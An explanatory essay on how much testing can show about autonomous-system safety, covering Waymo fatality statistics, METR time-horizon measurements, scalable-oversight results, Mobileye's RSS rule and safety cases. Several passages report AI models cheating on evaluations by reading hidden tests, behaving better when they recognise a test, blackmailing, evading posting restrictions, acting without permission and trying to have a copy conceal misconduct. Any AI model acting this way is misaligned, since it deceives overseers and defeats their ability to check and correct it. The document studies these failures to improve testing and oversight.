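| How much safer than people | Miles needed | Deaths expected with human drivers | Deaths expected with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 223 billion | 2,432 | 2,310 |
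| 20% | 13 billion | 144 | 115 |
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 20 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.6 billion | 6.4 | 1.3 |

Because δ is squared, halving the advantage roughly quadruples the distance required. As a system approaches human performance from either side, that distance grows without limit, and at exact parity no amount of driving would show a difference.

For a 20% advantage, the formula gives 13 billion miles and RAND gives 11.3 billion. The figures differ because RAND used the system's lower death rate to calculate the chance variation in both terms, while this formula uses the human rate for the first term, which assumes the system is no better than people. Both rely on a bell curve, which fits small counts badly, but the error happens to be small in the last row, where an exact calculation gives 578 million miles.

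The same arithmetic works for tasks instead of miles. If skilled people make a serious mistake in one job out of 1,000, it takes about 144,000 jobs to show that an AI agent that is 20% better really is better, and somebody has to check every one of those jobs for mistakes.

Regulators can reduce the distance required by setting a less demanding standard. Kalra and Paddock mention a test of "non-inferiority", which requires only that the cars be at most slightly worse than human drivers. If a regulator would accept cars up to 20% worse, and the cars were in fact 20% better, the distance would fall from 13 billion miles to about 3.7 billion. The regulator would then have to defend allowing cars that might be somewhat more dangerous than the drivers they replace.

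### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are more than enough to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. At RAND's injury rate for human drivers, a fleet with 80% fewer injuries would need only about 8 million miles to show that it was better. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from its human benchmark, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,025. A count of 185 would typically vary by about 14 in either direction by chance, which is far too little to explain the difference. The remaining doubts are about whether the benchmark is right, and driving more miles would not correct a wrong one.

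Even serious injuries are common enough that a fleet's safety can be tested against that of human drivers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 67 million miles in Los Angeles, and estimated that human drivers would have had 11. If that estimate is right, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 1 in 60,000 chance of recording none.

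Deaths are much rarer. By late August 2026, three crashes involving Waymos had killed people, and Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) says none was considered Waymo's fault. In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver rear-ended an empty Waymo in stopped traffic, in a collision that involved several other vehicles. Later that year in Arizona, a motorcyclist hit an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot.

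The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. An SUV hit a man who had walked into the street, and he then collided with a Waymo in the opposite lane. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports that police said the Waymo hit him, while Waymo said that he struck its left rear after it had slowed to about 5 mph. Waymo's comparison excludes this death because it covers five areas other than Dallas and stops at the end of June, so two of the three deaths occurred during its 271 million miles.

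Each death raises the upper bound on the death rate. With one death, the bound is the rate at which a fleet would have one death or none only 5% of the time. That rate is 4.7 ÷ n, compared with 3.0 ÷ n for no deaths and 6.3 ÷ n for two.

| Deaths | 95% upper bound | Bound at 271 million miles, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 1.10 | 275 million |
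| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 2.32 | 578 million |

Two deaths in 271 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, about a third below the national rate. But the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.32, more than twice the national rate. A fleet as deadly as the average human driver would have two or fewer deaths in that many miles 43% of the time.

The national rate is a crude benchmark for Waymo. It covers freeways and country roads as well as city streets. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison, especially in a pile-up like the one in San Francisco.

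These deaths belong in the count even though other people caused the crashes, because the national rate also includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers did nothing wrong. Counting only the deaths a Waymo causes would require comparing them with only the deaths a typical human driver causes. If that rate were half the national rate, a record with no deaths would have to be twice as long, about 550 million miles.

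At its pace in mid-2026, Waymo would need about 18 months after June to reach 578 million miles. If deaths continued at the same rate, there would be about two more by then, which would raise the target. A crash in Phoenix that November might also raise it. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* says that a car travelling at speed hit a stopped Waymo, and that the car's driver was reportedly in critical condition. A third death would raise the target to about 711 million miles, even if the Waymo was not at fault.

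### When old miles stop counting

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate, but developers update their software to lower that rate, and an update can also introduce a new fault. Strictly, the rule applies to one version of the software at a time. Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month, so it would have to leave its software unchanged for 16 months to collect 275 million miles on a single version.

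Few engineers would throw away the whole record after every small correction, since most of the system is unchanged. But counting the old miles as evidence for the updated system requires a separate argument that the update didn't make anything worse, and it takes a long time to accumulate enough new miles to check that argument. If an update made the cars ten times as deadly as human drivers, there would still be a 16% chance of no deaths in the first month.

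Moving the same software somewhere new can also invalidate a company's evidence that it is safe. Waymo (2025) declined to compare its cars with human drivers in Atlanta and Mountain View because the cars had driven too few miles there, although no crashes had been reported in Atlanta. By June 2026 its cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, still without a death. That record alone shows only that the death rate there is probably below 35 per 100 million miles, a limit 32 times the national rate.

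Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, which are a clearer warning. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo, which had suspended freeway driving earlier that year, could still drive on surface streets. Its good record there may be accurate, but it said little about how the cars would behave when they met construction workers on a freeway.

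Traffic also changes. If driverless cars become common, they will meet one another more often, and people may learn to cut in front of a car they expect to brake. The human benchmark changes too. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicle design improved. A system that only matched the 1994 rate would have had a death rate nearly 60% higher than that of human drivers in 2013.

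### Getting more from each mile

One way to reduce the required mileage is to count something more common than deaths. Shortly after the RAND report came out, the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested counting crashes (*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, 2016). He pointed out that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars will still have them. He read RAND's graph as requiring about a million miles for crashes, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

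Crash rates can stand in for death rates only if the machine's crashes are about as deadly as people's. RAND's figures imply one death for every 174 reported crashes by human drivers. A system with 80% fewer crashes would kill just as many people if each crash were five times as deadly. That could happen if a car almost never bumped into anything while parking but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian at full speed. Waymo's record suggests the opposite, with a larger reduction in serious injuries (95%) than in injuries overall. Serious injuries are probably the best available proxy for deaths, because they are closely related to deaths and common enough to count.

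A proxy must also measure the same thing throughout. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, but the looser federal reporting rules of 2025 probably explain some of the drop. In Los Angeles County, 82 of the 186 crashes that Waymo had reported so far in 2026 happened while its car was stopped, and those crashes reflect the behavior of other drivers more than Waymo's own driving.

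Another way to reduce the distance is to use what engineers already know. RAND's method assumes that nothing is known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes a study of how much driving adds to the claims engineers could already make. The post calls this approach more realistic, because nobody would develop a car without taking precautions to make it safe.

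Suppose a new car is either 80% safer than human drivers or twice as deadly, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. That record is about seven times as likely if the car is the safer kind. Someone who began with even odds should now be 88% sure that it is safe. Someone whose engineering evidence had already made them 90% sure should now be 98.5% sure. The first person would need about 212 million death-free miles in total to become equally sure.

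The final 98.5% confidence therefore depends largely on the initial 90%, and is mostly unfounded if the 90% is wishful thinking. A company that sells the car has a reason to overstate that starting figure. According to the post, strong claims remain hard to prove even with this method.

### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless taxis existed. A common target in civil aviation is for failures that could destroy an aircraft to happen at most once in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this target. That would take more than 340,000 years on one computer, or more than 340 years on a thousand computers running in parallel.

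In the early 1990s, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether "reliability growth" models offered a way around this. These models use the pattern of failures during testing to predict how reliability improves as programmers fix faults. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that the models don't remove the need for excessive testing either.

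Butler and Finelli also considered running several versions of a program, written by separate teams, so that the system can keep working when one version fails. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testing each version separately would take only 300,000 hours. But programs written by separate teams can fail on the same difficult case. If just 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, both will fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Ruling out such rare coincidences takes about as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid, and Butler and Finelli concluded that the extra versions did not make such high reliability measurable.

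Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, after reviewing growth models, failure-free testing, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence supported stronger claims than any one of them alone, but not strong enough to establish ultrahigh dependability. Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they distinguished meeting such a requirement from demonstrating that a product meets it, and said that the ability to demonstrate it was more often in doubt. An aircraft's software might fail less than once in a billion hours without anyone being able to prove it.

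According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, even though it states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Matching human drivers is a much easier target than aviation's one in a billion hours. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, or about 270 times aviation's rate, so a large taxi fleet may be able to gather enough evidence about deaths within a few years. If the public came to expect driverless cars to be as safe as airliners, operating experience could not show that they were.

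### When a system responds to being tested

The zero-failure rule also assumes that a system fails as often during a test as in ordinary use. This is usually reasonable for a car's brakes, which wear the same way whether or not they are being tested, but it isn't always true even of simple machines. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. Repeating that test would have made regulators more confident in a false conclusion about the cars' emissions on the road.

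An AI agent with evaluation awareness could produce the same result, whether or not anyone designed it to. Suppose an agent breaks a serious rule in one of every 1,000 real jobs, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. It will break the rule in about one test in 100,000. If testers run 30,000 tests and see no violations, they can use the zero-failure rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. The true rate in real jobs is ten times that limit, yet the agent had a 74% chance of passing. More tests of the same kind would mostly measure how the agent behaves when it recognises a test.

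Records from real use avoid part of this problem, because there is no separate test to recognise, but the trials still have to be independent. The 1,200 agents that shared a message board before the attack on Hugging Face can't be counted as 1,200 independent trials, because what one discovered could change what all the others did.

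## Testing systems that match or exceed their testers

A test needs a supply of tasks and a way to mark the results. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) calls whatever does the marking an oracle. It can be a program or a human expert, who needs clear criteria they can justify. Waymo has little trouble with either requirement, because the roads supply new situations every day and nobody needs special training to recognise a crash. People who test an AI agent as skilled as they are may run out of hard tasks and may be unable to tell which of its answers are right.

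Sifakis also strictly defines what it means to match a human. One system can replace another at a task if it succeeds in every case where the other does. Suppose a person completes 900 of 1,000 jobs and an agent completes 950. The agent has the better average, but it doesn't meet Sifakis's standard if it fails at any of the 900 jobs the person completed. By that standard, Waymo's cars did not match human drivers when one drove into a utility pole, regardless of their average performance.

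### Running out of hard tasks

METR distrusts its measurements beyond 16 hours because only five of the 228 tasks in the suite it used for most of 2026 would take a skilled person that long or longer. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so to locate it METR needs tasks that the model often fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of where its success rate would fall to half. With only five tasks of 16 hours or more, each additional success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated in February, the month after expanding it.

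Long tasks are expensive to make. METR can't make one by combining short ones, because it counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem. To find out how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In January METR increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

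This gets harder quickly. If horizons double every four months, a 16-hour horizon becomes 128 hours in a year. A person would need more than three working weeks to attempt one task of that length, and some attempts would fail.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, redoes METR's calculations without treating the human times as exact. If those times are all too high or too low by as much as individual testers typically differ, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. METR also averages only successful attempts. People who failed would probably have needed longer, and allowing for them raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect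 how fast they grow. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's strongest testers attempted the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't raise difficulty by the same amount each time either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for the systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) acknowledged in March that the choice of analysis affects the results more as the suite saturates.

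### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face the following month. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

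METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

| How METR treats an attempt that involved cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and the top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

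Treating cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, because it may have cheated on some tasks it could have done honestly. The resulting figure is still the most useful one for someone who needs the work done within the rules. Treating cheating as success credits the model with skills it may lack, although finding the loopholes takes some skill. Leaving the attempts out would be fair if the model cheated on tasks at random, but it has more to gain from cheating on hard ones. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

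METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. This seems sensible, but an assessor who relies on the trend could miss a model far above it, which is the kind of model that is most important to detect.

### New tasks and messier work

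By September, METR was using other kinds of test. It used five tasks over ten working days to assess how much Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research (METR, 2026). One task was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another used a collection of rated conceptual arguments.

METR published a larger update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the original tasks, though these times are again estimates. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models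 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The open-ended tasks partly address an old complaint about benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests a computer can mark favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in real work. METR accepts that the tasks in its earlier suite were "cleaner" than most paid work, and found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

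OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lends Naam some support. In October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those taking four to eight. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. But METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at about 11 hours, even when it counted cheating as failure. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because an OpenAI researcher who knows a project well may finish in three hours a task that would take METR's outside contractors much longer.

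### When the answer key is wrong

Tasks with clear answers also cause trouble if the answer key has mistakes. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 50 of them, and the models tested never make the same mistakes as the key. A weak model that gets half the questions wrong will lose marks on about 525, including about 25 that it answered correctly. A strong model that gets 1% wrong will lose marks on about 60, including about 50 that it answered correctly, so its measured failure rate is 6% when the true rate is 1%. The key is good enough for grading the weak model, but a perfect model would lose 50 marks, so the exam can barely distinguish the strong model from a perfect one.

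Audits of two leading benchmarks found far more mistakes than that. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, with automatic tests to check the solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that scores above 84% must be passing some of the flawed tests, perhaps by matching details that the problem didn't specify. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which can raise a score without any gain in skill. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, after finding errors in 42% of the problems.

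Testers cannot check original research against known answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Having already worked on the same questions, these researchers were unusually well qualified to judge, but they may have favoured their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample. Testers would have no such experts to ask about a question that nobody has worked on yet.

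### Looking for contradictions

Testers who don't know the right answer can still catch a model contradicting itself. If a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and a 40% chance that it won't, the two add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong by five points or more.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would at some point get worse, which is impossible. A model acting as a judge granted bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The chess result is especially useful because strong engines play better than any human who could check their answers.

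Passing these checks is little evidence that a model forecasts well. A model that answers every yes-or-no question with a 50% probability never contradicts itself on questions like the one about the bill, but its forecasts are useless.

### AI graders and weaker overseers

Developers can also have one AI model mark another's work, which is much faster than having people do it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and several people then review the flagged attempts. This saves reviewers a lot of reading, but they may never see cheating that wasn't flagged.

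An AI grader may also share the weaknesses of the system it grades. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warned in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a report for the US Department of Defense, that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways. A grader built on the same model as an agent could therefore mark the agent's mistakes as correct. METR's result on philosophical arguments is also discouraging, because arguments are the kind of work that a simple program can't grade.

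A developer could instead use an older, weaker model that it has more reason to trust, but a stronger system may outwit it. Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how often this would happen in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape an overseer. They measured the players' strength with Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. If one player is rated d points above another, its chance of winning an ordinary contest is:

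P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. They estimated how often the best such chain would succeed against a system whose general ability was 400 points above the first overseer's, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 91% of the time.

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
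|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden identities) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code (a flaw hidden in a program) | 10.0% |
| Wargames (an attempt to escape control) | 9.4% |

Success rates fell further against stronger systems. Debate may give the overseer a better chance because the facts support the side arguing for the truth.

Real overseers have some advantages that these games leave out. For example, they can limit a system's access, and they often get more than one chance to catch it. If an attack takes 20 steps and an overseer has an independent 10% chance of noticing each one, the overseer will catch the attack 88% of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because a system that has found a way to get one step past the overseer can reuse it for the others.

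### Recognising a test

The previous section's hypothetical agent behaved well in almost every test it recognised, and real models show similar behaviour. In blackmail experiments in 2025, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was being tested. The model blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. A tester who saw only the runs it called tests would underestimate the blackmail rate in the runs it called real by a factor of more than eight. Because the model's own answers determined the groups, though, something other than its stated belief may explain part of the difference.

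A good test result predicts good behaviour in use only if whatever caused the good behaviour in the test is also present in use. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, that cause disappears when the test ends. Making tests harder to distinguish from real work might help.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model said it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. This is a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models directly whether transcripts came from tests. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. METR reports "substantial situational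 awareness" and reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate.

A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can also be dangerous, because it could do things it would refuse to do if it knew the targets were real. Some models may have made this mistake in Anthropic's cyber exercises.

Examining how a system reaches its decisions may help. Sparrow and colleagues argued in 2018 that testers could not establish an autonomous system's dependability from its outward behaviour alone, and would need to examine its decision-making. Language models' written reasoning makes this partly possible, and OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not training models against their written reasoning, because punishing a model for suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions.

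METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it could probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. But in some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It says that determining whether a model behaves better or only hides its misconduct better requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary tests before release don't provide.

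### Is checking easier than doing?

Optimists reply that people can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. Checking a sudoku solution takes much less skill than finding it, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof that no mathematician had found. Checking works well when it covers everything people care about and the system can't tamper with the check. The flags in ExploitGym did not meet the first condition, because a correct flag did not show that an agent had obtained it by permitted means.

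The pattern of AI progress also supports the optimists' view. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make it easier to train models. AI may therefore overtake people first in the fields where people can best check its work. When models designed evaluations, which is more open-ended work, METR's staff could still recognise the bad designs.

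However, the same automatic checks can reward cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to read hidden tests show. Many safety claims are also hard to check because they are about the absence of something. A competent programmer can confirm that a program has a backdoor if shown the line, but to confirm that it has none, they would have to rule one out everywhere in the program. Sifakis notes that testing can disprove a claim about every possible case by finding one exception, but can't prove it unless the system is simple enough for testers to try every input.

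## Arguments for safety when testing is not enough

A developer that can't test every case needs another reason to believe its system is safe enough to use. Engineers have proposed several methods, such as simulating dangerous situations and proving mathematically that a car will keep a safe distance. Each method depends on an assumption and can fail if that assumption is false.

### Simulating chosen situations

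A test car may drive on real roads for months before a child runs out from behind a bus. In simulation, engineers can repeat that event a thousand times, at different speeds and in different weather. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) describes a setup in which a simulator runs the virtual traffic, a scenario generator steers it towards risky situations, and a monitor checks each run against written rules. The generator can also be a learning program. The one in *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) searches for dangerous situations, and its reward depends partly on a measure of safe following distance.

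The number of possible situations grows quickly with each feature that can vary. Six features with ten settings each give a million combinations, and a seventh makes it ten million. Sifakis and Harel suggest grouping situations that should give the same result, such as three vehicles following one another at similar speeds, and testing one from each group. This works if the engineers know which differences don't matter. If they ignore the colour of trucks, for example, they could miss that a car mistakes a white truck for a cloud.

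In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that checking the simulator is as hard as checking the car. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator predicts their software's accident risk to within one in a billion. They then change the software, and the new version has a one in 100 million chance of making an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator doesn't model how people react to that manoeuvre, the crash never appears in simulation, and the risk estimate is wrong by ten times the margin the engineers had established. The paper also warns that developers may tune a car to pass known scenarios without making it better at similar ones.

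All three worked for Mobileye, which was promoting a rival method, but their example doesn't depend on that. Sifakis and Harel still consider simulation and testing the only feasible way to validate a whole autonomous system, though simulation is much better at finding faults than at showing that none are left. They don't accept a low accident rate per simulated mile as proof of safety, because someone would first have to explain how simulated miles relate to real ones.

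### Proving that a car keeps its distance

A proof can cover infinitely many situations at once if somebody can state the rule precisely. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to do this for driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based it on the legal duty to take reasonable care. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and leaves enough room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car with traffic on every side can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it.

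The rule for following another car requires enough distance to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ (2·b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the time the car behind takes to react. The rule assumes that the car behind accelerates at a rate of at most a during that time and then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, and that the car in front brakes at a rate of at most b_max.

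Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the 0.5-second response time, the car behind covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second. It needs another 44.1 metres to stop, so it travels 54.35 metres in all. The car in front stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is the difference, about 29 metres.

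*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies the model, explains how a car applies the rule. While the car has at least the safe distance, it may accelerate or brake within its physical limits. When the distance is shorter, the car must carry out a set response within its reaction time, which here means braking at 5 m/s² or harder. The calculation covers the worst case the rule allows, so engineers don't need to simulate milder ones.

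The proof fails if the numbers are wrong. Suppose worn tyres on a wet road let the car behind brake at only 3 m/s², while the car in front still manages 8. The safe distance doubles to about 59 metres. A car that still kept 29 metres, as its rule requires, would hit the car in front at about 30 mph.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined such complications, including the shape of the road and conditions that change while a car is braking. They found that allowing for the worst case may severely restrict how a car can drive, and that in some situations nobody can guarantee safety. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye, so the criticism did not come only from competitors. In slides presented to NIST, the US standards agency, Intel identified the maximum braking value as the difficulty. The car behind can't easily determine how hard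 the car in front can brake. If it always allows for a sports car's braking, it will leave long gaps that other cars can cut into.

A proof also covers only the situation it describes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives a proof for two vehicles in a single lane and assumes that nothing arrives from outside, which it calls the "no comet" assumption. It also notes that the required responses can be harsh, which reduces comfort and uses more fuel.

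More importantly, the car has to detect the vehicle in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle this separately by giving the car at least two independent ways to detect any object. If each misses something dangerous once in about 30,000 hours, and their errors are independent, both will miss it at the same time about once in a billion hours. Engineers could then check each one on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving. But Butler and Finelli found the same assumption of independence unreliable for software written by separate teams, and it can fail for sensors too. Heavy rain, for example, can interfere with a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

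### Letting a simple program overrule a complicated one

Sifakis and Harel recommend building autonomous systems as hybrids, in which learned components interpret the surroundings and conventional software makes the decisions. They think neither method is good enough alone, because engineers can't write explicit rules for everything a car might see, and a single learned program that turns camera images into steering is too hard to explain or verify.

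Engineers can then verify the conventional parts on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. Sifakis and Harel call this "relative verification" and consider it the best a strict verifier can hope for in such a system. Because the result depends on that assumption, a proof that the braking software is correct won't protect a pedestrian whom the learned part fails to detect.

A hybrid can also use a trusted monitor to check an untrusted system's output against a few essential properties. When the monitor detects a violation, it switches control to a simpler system that can maintain safety, then switches back once the main system recovers. Intel's slides show RSS in this role. An AI planner proposes an action, and a checker tests it against the safe distance and substitutes the predefined response if necessary. The planner can be arbitrarily complex because the safety argument rests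 mostly on the checker.

The monitor must act early enough for the fallback to work. In the car-following example, another half-second of delay raises the safe distance from 29 to 44 metres. A monitor that relies on the main system's perception will also repeat its mistakes. Sifakis and Harel mention an autopilot that reportedly mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A monitor that received only the label "yellow light" would not have flagged slowing down as an error.

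Vehicles that are each safe alone may not behave well as a group. Four cars that arrive together at a four-way stop and strictly follow the right-of-way rule will wait for one another forever. This deadlock is harmless, but Sifakis and Harel consider dangerous combinations difficult to foresee during design.

The same design suits AI agents in one way, because an agent that is about to delete a database can usually stop safely where it is, which a car can't always do. However, the monitor needs a precise list of forbidden outcomes, and nobody has a formula for staying within what the user would have wanted that is comparable to the one for a car's safe following distance.

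### Releasing a system in stages

If nobody can predict every failure, a developer can try to find the first ones while they are still small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model did things that earlier tests had not shown. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post results only on an internal channel, but it got around its restrictions and posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such an obstacle.

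OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to a sequence that is not. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The replays were not exact repeats, which makes them weaker evidence. Still, without the trial, OpenAI might not have known what to look for.

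A small trial can miss a rare failure. If a model does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing it. Ten million tasks after release would produce about 1,000 failures. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, worries about such failures, which are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Starting with a small trial also doesn't protect against a first failure that nobody can undo.

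Staged release also assumes that the system is harmless before the first stage. On July 20, OpenAI reported that it had connected the Hugging Face attack to one of its own tests. The attack began during testing, so a more gradual release would not have prevented it.

Someone also has to be willing to stop a release, as OpenAI did in September when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

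### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case combines these methods in a single structured argument. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that such cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems is only beginning.

The author of a safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this driverless taxi is acceptably safe on the city's surface streets", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The argument explains why the evidence supports each claim. A simplified version might look like this:

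| Claim | Evidence | Argument | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
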